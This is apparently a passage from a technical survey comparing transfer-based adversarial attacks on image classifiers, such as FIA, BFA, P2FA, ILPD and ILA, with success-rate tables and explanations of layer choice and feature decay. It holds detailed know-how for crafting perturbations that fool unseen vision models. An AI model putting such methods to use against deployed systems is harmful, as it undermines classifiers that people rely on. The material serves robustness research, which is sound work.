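| Attack | From ResNet-50 | From VGG-19 | From Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
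| FIA | 78.1% | 92.3% | 58.7% |
| RPA | 83.9% | 93.0% | 62.1% |
| NAA | 53.2% | 75.9% | 63.8% |
| DANAA | 50.0% | 73.6% | 67.4% |
| BFA | 66.3% | 87.8% | 68.1% |
| SMP-Attack | 86.8% | 95.7% | 68.2% |

BFA scored more than 9 points higher than FIA with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, but 12 points lower with ResNet-50 and 4 or 5 points lower with VGG-19.

The two tests' results differ mostly for FIA. From ResNet-50 to Inception-v3, BFA's success rate was 75.3% in the second test and 84.8% in the benchmark. FIA's was 87.2% in the second test, more than twice its benchmark figure, so BFA's large lead in the benchmark depends on FIA's low score there. Two implementations of FIA can evidently perform very differently on surrogates with the same name, perhaps because they attack different layers or the networks were trained differently.

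In the second test, each attack was also combined with PIDIM, the random resizing and padding with patch-based steps that Wang, Guo and colleagues had used. On ResNet-50, this raised BFA's average by 1.4 points, while every other attack gained at least 6. But it raised BFA's average by 17.5 points on another eleven victims, all vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and compare them with one another. Nothing in BFA's design suggests a reason for this difference, and there may have been a problem in some of the BFA runs.

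With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, BFA's biggest gains over FIA on ordinary victims were about 12 points each on Inception-v4 and Inception-ResNet-v2, compared with 7 each on VGG-16 and ResNet-50. FIA already did best on the two Inception models, so they had the least room for improvement. This suggests that BFA's weights stress features common to the Inception family at least as much as features common to all networks.

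### P2FA: several moves in feature space

Liu and colleagues, whose paper shares three authors with BFA's, kept the importance weights but changed how the attack uses them. Their Pixel2Feature Attack (P2FA) is meant to overcome the one-step limit they had found in FIA and related attacks. It first perturbs the feature map directly, several times, guided by feature importance. It then inverts the result by finding an image whose features match the perturbed ones.

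The two-activation example shows how repeated moves can help. The activations start at (2, 1) with weights of (0.8, −0.6). One move of length 1 directly against the weights leads to (1.2, 1.6). A move of half that length leads to (1.6, 1.3). If the importance weights at that point have become (0, −1), the other half of the move should raise only the second activation, which leads to (1.6, 1.8). Both routes have the same total length, but the second stops changing the first activation once it no longer matters. This benefit depends on the weights changing along the way, because with constant weights both routes would end in the same place.

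FMAA addresses the same problem in pixel space, where the pixel budget and the surrogate's early layers limit how each step can change the features. In P2FA, those limits don't apply until the inversion. The drawback is that a freely perturbed feature map may not belong to any image within the budget, or to any image at all, so the inversion can only look for the closest match. Sabour and colleagues' feature matching, which altered one photograph until its features resembled another's, had a similar problem, although its target did come from a real image.

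P2FA did nearly as well as BFA in the benchmark, with 84.0% from ResNet-50 to Inception-v3. Wang, Ge and colleagues credit both the repeated perturbation and the inversion.

### Better weights or more gradients?

Averaging more gradients improves these attacks by itself. Zhang and colleagues found that NAA transferred better as they put more images on the path, and they stopped at 30 only to limit computation. Comparing two kinds of weights is therefore informative only if both are averaged over the same number of gradients.

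Two experiments are good evidence that the choice of distorted copies matters. In the clearest comparison, by Wang, Guo and colleagues, FIA did much better with random masks than with Gaussian noise. Both versions average over distorted copies, so extra computation is unlikely to explain the gap. The patch experiment in *SMP-Attack*, which changes only the shape of the masks, supports the same conclusion.

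NAA and FIA also use similar amounts of computation, as each normally averages 30 gradients. In the *SMP-Attack* timings, NAA took 2.31 seconds per image and FIA 2.74, so NAA's advantage in Zhang and colleagues' experiments did not come from extra computation. In the same supplement, however, NAA trailed FIA by 25 points on ResNet-50 and 16 on VGG-19, and led by 5 on Inception-v3. DANAA improved on NAA only on Inception-v3. Zhang and colleagues and Jin and colleagues each used three Inception-type surrogates, one ResNet and no VGG, which may have favoured path-based weights.

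Reruns of older attacks add to the uncertainty. For FDA, with ResNet-152 as the surrogate and Inception-v3 as the victim, Zhang and colleagues report a success rate of 83.9%, while Jin and colleagues report 15.7%, although both describe the same kind of test set and the same budget. Because two runs of one attack can differ by 68 percentage points, a difference of a few points between weighting schemes is weak evidence that one is better.

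Of the four rival weighting schemes in the table, only RPA beat FIA on all three surrogates. Its advantage was modest, from less than 1 point on VGG-19 to about 6 on ResNet-50. It took 6.11 seconds per image, more than twice as long as FIA. The extra time could come from making the patches, computing more gradients, or both. SMP-Attack's masks took less time, at 5.15 seconds, but they were made with a fast C++ implementation, so running times are only a rough measure of how many gradients an attack uses. Adding the step on the first layer raised FIA's time from 2.74 to 4.97 seconds and SMP-Attack's to 11.25.

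These timings do not include BFA, and its preliminary attack on the surrogate adds computation that FIA does not need. To test BFA's weights directly, one could run FIA with the same number of gradients as BFA, or use BFA's weights in FIA's original loss.

Extra computation does not guarantee better transfer, though. NEAA, the slowest attack timed, took 17.82 seconds per image, but with ResNet-50 as the surrogate it averaged 47.8% on the ten victims, 30 points below FIA.

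## How does ILPD merge the two stages into one?

ILA's dot product ignores movement perpendicular to the guide, so the features can drift away from the guide during the second run. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* argues that this drift weakens transfer, and it replaces the two runs with one. Li, Guo and Chen, who had developed the regression guide, wrote the paper with Zuo. Their criticism also applies to their earlier method, which improved the guide but kept the dot product.

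### What drift does to the victim

Li, Zuo and colleagues measured the effect on CIFAR-10 with two VGG-19 networks, a surrogate and a victim, that shared all their layers up to the attacked one. The networks therefore computed identical feature maps at that layer and differed only in g, the layers above it. The researchers ran ten steps of I-FGSM to obtain the guide. They then recorded both networks' losses as they varied how far the feature perturbation extended along the guide and how closely it aligned with the guide's direction.

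For a fixed direction, longer perturbations raised the loss on both networks. Among perturbations that extended equally far along the guide, which score equally under ILA's objective, those that strayed further from it produced a lower loss on the victim. ILA's perturbation had a cosine of about 0.90 with the guide, which means that for every unit the features moved along the guide, they moved almost half a unit perpendicular to it. It was less effective against the victim than some shorter perturbations that pointed straight along the guide.

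Sharing the lower layers isolates the effect of drift, but it also makes the test easier than a real attack, where the victim computes different features from the same image. The test also doesn't show that an image within the pixel budget could produce the perfectly aligned perturbations. The budget may not allow a larger feature change in exactly the guide's direction, so ILA's second run can't simply follow that direction.

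The drop in the victim's loss matters more here than any drop in the surrogate's. Li and colleagues had already found that their regression guide changed ResNet-50's features more than ILA did and transferred better, even though the surrogate's loss was slightly lower.

### One loss, computed on decayed features

ILPD looks for the guide and the larger perturbation at the same time. It shrinks, or decays, the feature perturbation by a factor γ before passing it to the upper layers, and maximises the ordinary classification loss there:

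x′ = argmax L( g( h(x) + (1/γ)(h(x′) − h(x)) ), y ), with no pixel of x′ further than ε from x.

The input to g is a mixture of two feature maps, (1/γ)h(x′) + (1 − 1/γ)h(x). Each step of the attack runs as follows.

1. The attacker passes the clean image and the current adversarial image through the surrogate as far as the chosen layer.
2. The attacker mixes the two feature maps. With γ = 10, the mixture is 10% adversarial and 90% clean.
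3. The upper layers classify the mixture, and the attacker computes the cross-entropy loss.
4. Backpropagation carries the gradient through g and h to the pixels of x′, and the usual sign step and clipping follow.

ILPD uses the decayed perturbation in place of ILA's guide. If the decayed perturbation is enough to fool g, its direction is adversarial, and the image already moves the features γ times as far in that direction. With γ = 2, for example, the guide (3, 1) from the two-activation example could arise only if the image produced the feature perturbation (6, 2). The cosine between the decayed and full perturbations is always 1 because one is a multiple of the other.

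ILPD needs no random noise to start. At the first step the clean and adversarial feature maps are the same, so the mixture equals the clean features and the gradient points the same way as I-FGSM's. Setting γ = 1 turns the attack into I-FGSM.

The argument guarantees the direction and relative length of the full perturbation, but not its effect on the loss, because g is non-linear. In an invented example, an activation rises by r above its clean value. The logit for "dog" is r, and the logit for the correct label, "cat", is 4 until r passes 8, then rises by 4 per unit. With γ = 2, a real rise of 10 becomes a decayed rise of 5, and g predicts "dog", with a logit of 5 against 4 for "cat". At the full rise of 10, g predicts "cat", with a logit of 12 against 10 for "dog". The larger γ is, the further the full perturbation lies from the point where the attack checked the loss. Li, Zuo and colleagues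 therefore kept 1/γ between 0.1 and 0.5 in their main experiments.

Very large values of γ would also bring back the problem that ILPD was designed to solve. When the decayed perturbation is tiny, the loss is almost linear in it:

L ≈ L(g(h(x)), y) + (1/γ) · c · (h(x′) − h(x)),

where c is the gradient of the loss with respect to the features, taken at the clean image. Only the dot product depends on x′, so in this limit ILPD becomes ILAP with c as its guide, and it no longer penalises sideways movement. It also comes close to FIA with the raw gradient as its weights, although FIA uses the gradient of the correct label's logit instead of the loss.

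In a direct comparison, ILPD produced a smaller feature perturbation than ILA but raised the victim's loss more, to 4.54 versus 4.08. The "larger" perturbation in the argument is therefore larger than ILPD's own decayed guide, but not necessarily larger than ILA's perturbation.

### Why decay might align the surrogate's gradient with the victim's

Li, Zuo and colleagues also explain ILPD in terms of gradients. A transfer attack should work best when the surrogate's and victim's gradients point in similar directions. On pairs of separate VGG-19 networks, they found that the gradients grew less similar over successive I-FGSM iterations.

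They assume that the lower layers of the two networks behave similarly and look for the difference in g. Two parts of the backward pass through g can differ between networks. One is the set of ReLUs that are active, since a ReLU with a zero output blocks the gradient. The other is the gradient of the loss at the logits. If z stands for the logits, cross-entropy equals ln Σₖ exp(zₖ) minus the correct label's logit, and its gradient is

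p − y,

where p lists the predicted probabilities and y is now a list with 1 for the correct label and 0 for every other.

In tests of I-FGSM on ten pairs of networks, replacing either p − y or the pattern of active ReLUs in the surrogate's gradient with the victim's improved transfer considerably. A real attacker couldn't make these replacements, but they isolate the effect of each part. Using the victim's p − y helped more in the early steps, while using its ReLU pattern helped slightly more by the end.

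The probabilities differ because the attack optimises the image against the surrogate, so the surrogate is usually more wrong about it than the victim is. In an invented two-class example, the image is a photograph of a cat. After a few steps, the surrogate assigns 0.05 to "cat" and 0.95 to "dog", so its p − y is (−0.95, +0.95). The victim still assigns 0.70 and 0.30, so its p − y is (−0.30, +0.30). Mixing clean features back in might return the surrogate to 0.60 and 0.40, which would make its p − y (−0.40, +0.40), much closer to the victim's.

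With only two classes, though, p − y always points along (−1, +1). Decay changes its length, which the sign step ignores. A change of direction needs at least three classes, as in this second invented case:

| Network | Probabilities of cat, dog, fox | p − y | Cosine with the victim's p − y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 | (−0.40, 0.20, 0.20) | 1 |
| Surrogate, full perturbation | 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 | (−0.95, 0.90, 0.05) | 0.89 |
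| Surrogate, decayed perturbation | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | (−0.50, 0.30, 0.20) | 0.99 |

Without decay, the surrogate's gradient points almost entirely toward changing the prediction from cat to dog, although the victim model gives fox as high a probability as dog. Each I-FGSM step can widen this mismatch, because following a gradient that works only on the surrogate moves the two models' predictions further apart.

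ILPD kept the gradients better aligned, especially after the first 20 of 100 steps. By the last step, its success rate was 4.00 points higher than I-FGSM's. The probabilities and active ReLUs were also closer to the victim's.

The probabilities alone probably don't explain the gain. The Fuzziness-tuned attack also changes p, by rescaling the confidences and applying a temperature to the logits, but it doesn't change the hidden features. In the benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, it fooled VGG-16 on 57.3% of the images, compared with 57.9% for MI-FGSM. However, rescaling may not bring p closer to the victim's. ILPD changes the features, so it can affect both p and which ReLUs are active.

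### ILA and NAA as gradients near the clean image

The same analysis applies to several older attacks. If the loss is nearly linear over the length of ILA's guide and the baseline attack moved the features roughly along the loss gradient, the guide is approximately a positive multiple of the gradient at the clean features. ILA then amounts to I-FGSM with the clean image's feature gradient in place of the current image's. Li, Zuo and colleagues apply the same interpretation to ILA++ and NAA, ignoring the noise or altered copies that those attacks add.

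The second condition is strong. Near-linearity determines how much the loss changes along the guide, but many directions could produce the same change. In addition, the baseline attack changes pixels, and the lower layers limit which feature changes can result, so its path through feature space may differ considerably from the gradient. The account is better at explaining why these attacks all beat I-FGSM than at describing what each one computes.

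On this reading, the attacks differ in where they take the gradient of g. I-FGSM takes it at the current adversarial features, and ILA and NAA take it, approximately, at or near the clean ones. ILPD takes it at an intermediate point that depends on γ and moves as the image changes. LinBP, the stronger baseline that Guo and colleagues used, deals with the mismatch in active ReLUs but not the difference in probabilities.

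### Results on ImageNet and CIFAR-10

For the main ImageNet test, Li, Zuo and colleagues made adversarial versions of 5,000 images on ResNet-50, with ε at 8 out of 255. Every attack ran for 100 steps. The 13 victims included a second ResNet-50, seven other convolutional networks of fairly standard design, and five models that resemble the surrogate much less: four vision transformers and MLP-Mixer, which uses neither convolution nor attention. ConvNeXt-B, a newer convolutional network, also proved hard to fool. These are some of the attack success rates:

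| Attack | DenseNet-121 | VGG-19 | Inception-v3 | ConvNeXt-B | Swin-B (transformer) | Average of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 49.24% | 44.98% | 22.14% | 9.68% | 5.16% | 22.36% |
| DI²-FGSM | 90.28% | 83.50% | 50.84% | 29.76% | 13.92% | 46.88% |
| NAA | 86.16% | 82.96% | 57.40% | 19.86% | 11.56% | 46.36% |
| ILA++ | 84.78% | 78.48% | 50.98% | 30.28% | 16.50% | 46.99% |
| ILPD | 90.68% | 88.10% | 64.70% | 44.54% | 26.88% | 57.06% |

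ILPD had the highest attack success rate on all 13 victim models. Its lead was smallest where transfer was already easy, as on DenseNet-121, where random resizing and padding did almost as well without any feature objective. On the four transformers, ILPD raised the average success rate from I-FGSM's 4.3% to 23.5%, but more than three-quarters of the images were still classified correctly.

On CIFAR-10, with VGG-19 as the surrogate and ε = 4, ILPD had an average attack success rate of 62.82% across seven victim models, compared with 58.94% for ILA++, 54.10% for NAA and 48.62% for I-FGSM. On PyramidNet, the hardest victim to attack, ILPD was only slightly ahead of ILA++, with 19.44% against 18.86%.

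The researchers also attacked four ImageNet models trained for robustness. ILPD's success rate averaged 24.66%, ahead of NAA at 20.53%, ILA++ at 18.68% and I-FGSM at 10.56%. Most of its lead over NAA came from a robust EfficientNet, which ILPD fooled on 50.02% of the images and NAA on 37.02%. On a robust ResNet-50, ILPD reached 11.42% and NAA 10.80%, hardly above I-FGSM's 9.10%. ILPD also came first against two other defences, though its success rates were low. It reached 12.90% against randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote, and 20.03% against NRP, which is meant to remove the perturbation before classification.

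Some details of the set-up may have favoured ILPD. Its designers tuned γ but ran the competing attacks with their published settings. They also added fresh Gaussian noise to the clean image at every step, because NAA and ILA++ also use random changes. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.05 on a 0-to-1 scale, or about 13 out of 255, which is more than the attack's budget. With γ = 10, most of what g receives comes from a noisy copy of the clean image. Over 100 steps, this resembles the way FIA and NAA average over altered copies. A run without the noise would show how much of the 10-point lead comes from decay alone.

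The same four researchers describe two further problems with tests of this kind in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo et al., 2023). They warn that many new attacks are shown to work only on top of plain I-FGSM, so random changes to the input might bring the same benefit. They also found that skipping a victim's usual resizing and cropping makes it look more vulnerable than it is. For I-FGSM examples made on ResNet-50, the victims' average accuracy was 86.16% without these operations and 87.79% with them. The ILPD experiments used I-FGSM as the basic attack and left the images uncropped. The missing operations probably raised all the success rates a little without changing the order of the attacks.

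The first warning is more serious, but ILPD passes a test of it. Combining ILPD with DI²-FGSM gave an average success rate of 63.23%, the best in the paper. On ConvNeXt-B, the rate was 29.76% for DI²-FGSM, 44.54% for ILPD and 53.42% for the combination. Input changes evidently can't replace decay, since adding decay to them raised the rate by almost 24 points. ILPD also raised the ConvNeXt-B rate of MI-FGSM from 13.18% to 48.00%, and that of Admix, which blends in small amounts of other images, from 15.14% to 47.94%.

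### How much decay works best

Li, Zuo and colleagues found that attacks transferred better with every value of γ above 1 they tried than with no decay. The best value was 10 on ImageNet and about 3.3 on CIFAR-10. Ten was the largest value they tested, so a larger one might do better on ImageNet, but they left that question to later work.

This result is hard to reconcile with the original argument for ILPD. At γ = 10, success with the decayed perturbation is the least informative about the loss at the full one, and the objective is closest to the dot product that permits drift. The gradient account can explain the result, because more decay keeps the surrogate's prediction closer to correct, which should help as long as the victim still classifies the image correctly or nearly so. It would also explain why the best γ differs between datasets, because the ideal amount of decay depends on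 how much less the attack has changed the victim's prediction than the surrogate's. CIFAR-10 victims were easier to fool on average, which fits a smaller γ, but the two experiments also differ in surrogate, layer and budget.

### Adding noise to the features instead

The Feature Augmentation attack (FAUG) also alters hidden features only while the attack computes its gradients. In Wang, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples by Feature Augmentation*, the upper layers receive

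h(x′) + η,

where η is random noise with a mean of zero. The attack draws new noise at each step, computes the ordinary classification loss, and updates the image with MI-FGSM. ILPD moves the features back towards those of the clean image, while FAUG scatters them around their current position. The purpose of the scatter is to make the gradients more varied, so that the perturbation can't depend on precise feature values in the surrogate. Like ILPD, FAUG needs no preliminary attack, and the noise adds almost no computation.

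Wang, Yao and colleagues used each of eight networks as the surrogate and attacked the other seven, with ε = 16 and ten steps. FAUG's success rate averaged 59.96%, compared with 52.39% for MI-FGSM. In their abstract, they report a much larger gain of 26.22 points, but this is over a weaker attack, TI-FGSM, on a single surrogate, DenseNet-121. On that surrogate, FAUG gained 9.8 points over MI-FGSM, from which it differs only by the added noise. Adding the noise to four stronger gradient attacks raised their success rates by an average of only 1.98 points. Several of these attacks already sample gradients at neighbouring or rescaled images, which may give them much of the variety that the noise provides.

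The noise can also lower the success rate. On ResNet-50, the average success rate was 61.87% with noise at the first convolution but 46.57% at the worst layer tested, compared with 55.57% for MI-FGSM without noise. On Visformer-S, a vision transformer, it ranged from 37.04% to 74.24% depending on the layer. The kind of noise mattered much less, with normal and uniform noise within a point of each other on both networks. The FAUG paper acknowledges that the method is sensitive to the layer and the strength of the noise. Both were chosen by comparing success rates on the victim models.

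In an independent test with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Gao, 2026) measured an average success rate of 13.4% for PGD and 18.4% for FAUG across ten victims. FAUG did better on nine of them, but on MobileNet its success rate was 32.34%, compared with 36.58% for PGD.

The benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues runs both attacks with the same surrogate, ResNet-50, and ε = 16. It also includes Diversifying the High-level Features (DHF), which combines the two ideas by randomly adjusting features in the later layers and mixing them with clean ones.

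| Attack | Change to the hidden features | VGG-16 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | None | 57.9% | 14.5% |
| FAUG | Random noise | 69.5% | 26.1% |
| DHF | Random adjustment and clean features | 74.4% | 25.3% |
| ILPD | Clean features | 87.4% | 44.6% |

ILPD's lead over FAUG suggests that moving features towards those of the clean image helps more than adding noise to them. However, the two attacks alter different layers, and DHF, which also mixes in clean features, does not beat FAUG on ViT. Applying FAUG's noise and ILPD's decay at the same layer would separate the effect of mixing in clean features from that of layer depth.

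## Does better transfer cost strength on the surrogate, and which layer should be attacked?

One would expect a feature attack to fool the surrogate less often than an attack on the output loss, because it does not directly optimize for fooling the surrogate. Part of this gap is unavoidable in principle. If an attacker could find the image with the highest output loss within the pixel budget, no other objective could produce a higher loss on the same network.

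White-box strength is measured by success rate, though, and an attack can reach a much lower loss than another while fooling the surrogate just as often. Suppose an output attack lowers the correct label's probability to 0.0001, a cross-entropy loss of 9.21. A feature attack lowers it only to 0.1, a loss of 2.30, but raises a wrong label's probability to 0.8. Both attacks succeed. Experiments are needed to measure how many successes feature attacks lose in practice.

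### Success rates on the surrogate

Wang, Guo and colleagues measured how often each attack in the FIA paper fooled its own surrogate. NRDM, FDA and FIA all attacked the same layer of each surrogate.

| Surrogate | MI-FGSM | NRDM | FDA | FIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 100.0% | 90.2% | 81.3% | 98.3% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 99.3% | 77.0% | 78.3% | 89.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 99.8% | 95.4% | 95.3% | 99.5% |
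| VGG-16 | 100.0% | 93.2% | 95.7% | 99.8% |

FIA lost the least white-box strength of the three on every surrogate. On VGG-16 it lost 0.2 points compared with MI-FGSM and gained almost 12 points of average transfer. On Inception-ResNet-v2 it lost 10 points, but an attacker would still prefer it there because it fooled one victim, Inception-v3, on 81.1% of the images, compared with 60.2% for MI-FGSM.

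Huang and colleagues ran ILA on a range of layers in four CIFAR-10 networks, using I-FGSM to generate the guide. The table shows each surrogate's accuracy on the adversarial examples made using that surrogate, so lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Surrogate | I-FGSM | ILA at the layer chosen for transfer | ILA at the layer that hurt the surrogate most |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 3.3% | 7.6% | 1.8% |
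| SENet-18 | 2.4% | 7.9% | 2.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | 2.6% | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| GoogLeNet | 0.9% | 0.8% | 0.4% |

In ResNet-18, the layer chosen for transfer was the third of the four main blocks. Attacking that block with ILA left the surrogate with more than twice the accuracy it had under I-FGSM, but attacking the fourth block reduced its accuracy to 1.8%. Results for SENet-18 were similar. On DenseNet-121 and GoogLeNet, ILA at the layer chosen for transfer lowered the surrogate's accuracy more than I-FGSM did, so better transfer did not weaken the attack on the surrogate. In all four networks, the layer where ILA lowered the surrogate's accuracy most was deeper than the one chosen for transfer.

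This comparison ran I-FGSM with a step size of 0.002, which is not its strongest setting. In Huang and colleagues' step-size test, a step of 0.014 reduced ResNet-18's accuracy to 0.6%. A better-tuned I-FGSM would probably have beaten ILA on that surrogate whichever layer ILA attacked, so the paper's finding that ILA can also be the stronger white-box attack depends partly on a weak baseline.

### Weakness on the surrogate does not by itself improve transfer

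An attack that is weaker on the surrogate does not necessarily transfer better. FDA fooled the Inception-v3 surrogate almost 19 percentage points less often than MI-FGSM did, and its average success rate on the six ordinary victim models was also lower, at 32.7% compared with 36.7%.

The regression experiments by Guo and colleagues test the same idea more closely, because they vary the objective or the guide while keeping the surrogate (ResNet-50) and the perturbation budget (8/255) fixed. The first column shows success on the surrogate, and the second shows average success on ten victim models.

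| Attack | Surrogate | Victims |
|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 100.00% | 27.46% |
| ILA | 99.96% | 60.02% |
| ILA++ | 99.96% | 63.38% |
| ILA++, direction only | 99.94% | 25.66% |
| Guide from random pixel noise | 90.94% | 21.25% |
| Guide from random feature noise | 68.44% | 12.26% |

ILA more than doubled the success rate on the victims and lost only 0.04 points on the surrogate. The direction-only version, which ignores the length of the feature perturbation, lost all of the gain in transfer but almost nothing on the surrogate. The two noise guides did worse on both the victims and the surrogate. ElasticNet also did worse on both as Guo and colleagues made it set more weights to zero, and its success on the surrogate fell from 99.92% to 98.16%.

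Attacks on the output loss can also improve transfer without losing strength on the surrogate. In the benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, EMI-FGSM improves MI-FGSM's momentum by averaging gradients from several points along the previous gradient's direction. It fooled the surrogate, ResNet-50, on 100.0% of the images, compared with 99.9% for MI-FGSM, and fooled VGG-16 on 84.7%, compared with 57.9%. One-step FGSM fooled ResNet-50 on only 49.2% and VGG-16 on 54.6%, so it was much weaker than MI-FGSM on the surrogate and transferred slightly worse.

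Among feature attacks, higher surrogate scores sometimes go with better transfer. One example comes from *Disrupting Semantic and Abstract Features for Better Adversarial Transferability*, which introduced SAFER, the attack that computes FIA-style weights from copies altered by BlockMix and Self-Mix. With Inception-v4 as the surrogate, the results were as follows:

| Attack | Inception-v4 (surrogate) | Inception-v3 | ResNet-152 |
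|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 100.0% | 59.7% | 38.8% |
| FIA | 90.2% | 75.0% | 65.2% |
| RPA | 92.8% | 79.1% | 69.0% |
| NAA | 96.1% | 81.8% | 71.4% |
| SAFER | 96.3% | 85.7% | 78.8% |

The four feature attacks rank in the same order in every column. MI-FGSM does not fit this pattern, since it has the highest surrogate score and by far the worst transfer. The ranking is less consistent on other surrogates. On ResNet-152, for instance, all four feature attacks scored between 97.5% and 98.8% on the surrogate, a range too narrow to infer much about transfer.

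An experiment in SAFER supports this. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, BlockMix alone gave a surrogate score of 96.2% and fooled Inception-v4 on 69.7% of the images. Self-Mix alone gave 96.0% and 78.9%. Using both gave 98.5% and 86.5%, so better weights evidently helped the attack on both networks.

The best evidence of a trade-off between transfer and strength on the surrogate comes from MI-FGSM's step size. When Huang and colleagues raised it from 0.002 to 0.008 with ResNet-18 as the surrogate, the surrogate's accuracy fell from 5.9% to 0.6%, but SENet-18's rose from 35.0% to 43.0% and GoogLeNet's from 46.1% to 56.1%. The attack became stronger on the surrogate and weaker on the other networks, as would be expected if it were overfitting to the surrogate. Step sizes above 0.008 made little further difference. The same increase in I-FGSM, which has no momentum, strengthened the attack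 on the surrogate and hardly affected the other networks, so even this trade-off depends on the attack's update rule.

### ILA's rule for choosing a layer

The layer has a much larger effect on ILA than the step size has on I-FGSM. An attacker who can't test on the victim needs a way to choose it from the surrogate alone, and Huang and colleagues propose one based on how far ILA enlarges the features. They define the disturbance value at layer l as

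‖h_l(x″) − h_l(x)‖ / ‖h_l(x′) − h_l(x)‖,

where x′ is the baseline example and x″ is the ILA example. In the two-activation example, the baseline's feature perturbation (3, 1) has a length of 3.16. An ILA perturbation of (5, −2) has a length of 5.39, so its disturbance value is 1.70. A value of 1 would mean that ILA had moved the features no further than the baseline attack did.

The rule works as follows.

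1. The attacker runs the baseline attack on the surrogate to obtain the guides.
2. For each candidate layer, the attacker runs ILA on that layer.
3. The attacker measures the disturbance value of each ILA example at every layer, including the layers that ILA did not target, and draws one curve for each target layer.
4. The attacker chooses the deepest layer that still produces a peak in its curve.

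In ResNet-18, the attack on the third block produces the last peak. Attacks on deeper layers can't move the features much further than I-FGSM already has.

With I-FGSM as the baseline, the rule found the best layer for nine of the twelve pairings of surrogate and victim. GoogLeNet was the surrogate in all three misses. The rule chose a layer near the end of that network, but a pooling layer near the beginning transferred better by 0.6 to 1.3 points. The gap was larger when the baseline was the Carlini–Wagner attack, which also targets the output. From GoogLeNet to DenseNet-121, attacking the rule's layer left the victim with 58.3% accuracy, compared with 51.0% for the best layer.

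This is a good record, but Huang and colleagues derived the rule by noticing which curves belonged to the attacks that transferred best, and tested it on the same four networks. A fairer test would use other networks.

The best layer also depends on the baseline attack used as the guide. With one-step FGSM as the baseline, Huang and colleagues fixed the ResNet-18 layer at the final linear layer, which outputs the logits, instead of the third block. Attacking that layer with ILA lowered accuracy from 47.7% to 2.0% on the surrogate and from 63.6% to 42.6% on SENet-18. This is some evidence against the idea that the best layer is the last one whose features other networks share, because changing the baseline attack does not change which features two networks share.

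### Why ILA transfers best from a middle layer

Huang and colleagues explain the best layer by three factors. Two of them favour deeper layers, and the third eventually cancels their advantage.

The first factor is the quality of the guide. To measure it, they define a best transfer direction. Given a large set M of different networks, let x* be the image within the pixel budget that changes the prediction of as many of them as possible:

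x* = argmax Σ 1[m(x′) ≠ m(x)], summed over every network m in M.

The term 1[…] equals 1 if network m changes its prediction and 0 if it doesn't. The best transfer direction is x* − x, divided by its length. Nobody can compute it for every possible network, so Huang and colleagues estimated it with a perturbation that fooled all four of their CIFAR-10 networks. They then compared how this perturbation and an ordinary I-FGSM perturbation changed the surrogate's features. The angle between the two feature changes shrank with depth, so I-FGSM is a better guide to the transfer direction at later layers.

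Layer size may explain some of this shrinkage. A CIFAR-10 network ends in ten logits, and any successful attack has to lower the correct one relative to the others. Two successful attacks can therefore differ less in their logits than in a feature map with thousands of activations.

To test the first factor, Huang and colleagues gave ILA the perturbation that fools all four networks as its guide. As they had predicted, transfer improved a great deal at early layers and little at later ones. Some improvement was expected, because the new guide came from an attack on the victims as well as the surrogate. But the larger gain at early layers suggests that a poor guide is one reason ILA does badly there.

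The second factor is linearity. ILA scores an image by a dot product, so feature maps with the same score lie on a flat surface perpendicular to the guide. ILA in effect treats the surrogate's decision boundary, where the predicted label changes, as one of these surfaces. The real boundary is curved because of the nonlinear functions between the chosen layer and the output. Fewer of these functions follow later layers, so the flat approximation improves. It can be exact for the features that enter the last layer, because two labels tie where two weighted sums of those features are equal.

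The third factor is that the surrogate's last layers can be too linear. For transfer, ILA needs to approximate a boundary that many networks share. Huang and colleagues imagine this as the boundary the networks would produce by majority vote, and call it the true decision boundary. They expect it to be smoother than the surrogate's boundary at most layers, because voting averages out the irregularities of individual networks. But at the end of the surrogate, the surrogate's boundary is perfectly flat, so the true boundary can't be flatter and is probably more curved. ILA's flat surface then fits only the surrogate.

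They tested this by adding three linear layers to ResNet-18 just before its last layer, in one version with a nonlinear function after each added layer and in the other without. Consecutive linear layers with no nonlinear functions between them are equivalent to one linear layer, so the linear version had a longer linear stretch at its end. Its transfer dropped more steeply towards the end of the network than the nonlinear version's, as the third factor predicts. The nonlinear version also transferred worse at earlier layers, as the second factor predicts. The test is sensible, but it involves only two modified networks, and the added functions may also have changed what those networks learned.

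The third factor still has a problem, because late layers discard information about the image. Two images with the same late features in the surrogate may therefore get different labels from a victim, in which case the majority vote has no definite boundary in the surrogate's feature space, flat or curved. The practical conclusion would be the same, since changes in the surrogate's late features would still poorly predict the victim's output.

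The three factors also explain the rule about peaks. A peak means that ILA moved the features much further than I-FGSM did. If ILA's flat boundary matched the surrogate's real one, I-FGSM would presumably have moved them as far. The last peak therefore marks a layer that is late enough for the flat boundary to be a fairly good approximation, but where ILA can still move the features further than I-FGSM.

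According to Huang and colleagues, only the second factor matters for fooling the surrogate, because the attack doesn't need to match any other network. White-box strength should therefore keep improving with depth after transfer has begun to decline. This happened on ResNet-18, where the third block was the best target for transfer and the fourth was best for fooling the surrogate. Most of the apparent trade-off in ILA therefore comes from the choice of layer.

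### Layer tests on FIA, NAA and SAFER

Attacks based on importance weights show a similar pattern across layers. Zhang and colleagues ran NAA on layers from each stage of Inception-v3. Attacking the deepest layers worked best on the surrogate, while attacking the middle layers gave the best transfer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that early features have too little influence on the output and that attacks on deep features overfit to the surrogate.

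Wang, Guo and colleagues also found that middle layers worked best for FIA, on both Inception-v3 and VGG-16. They attribute this to middle layers separating the classes well without yet depending closely on the network's architecture. They chose the third convolution of the third block in VGG-16 and the end of the second of four blocks in ResNet-152.

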